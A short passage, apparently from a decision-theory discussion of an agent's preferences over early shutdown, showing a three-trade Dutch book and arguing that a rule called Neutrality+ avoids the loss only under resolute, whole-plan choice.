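| Now: buy the conditional ticket at 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Now: buy 0.4 of a ticket on the warning for 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| After a warning: sell a ticket on early shutdown at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Resolute choice again avoids the loss. An agent that judged the three trades as a single plan would turn them down, because together they lose 0.20 at either length. But to stick to that judgement after the warning, it would have to refuse a sale that Neutrality+ recommends at that point. The rule protects the agent from the bookmaker only if the agent applies it to the whole plan rather than to each choice separately.
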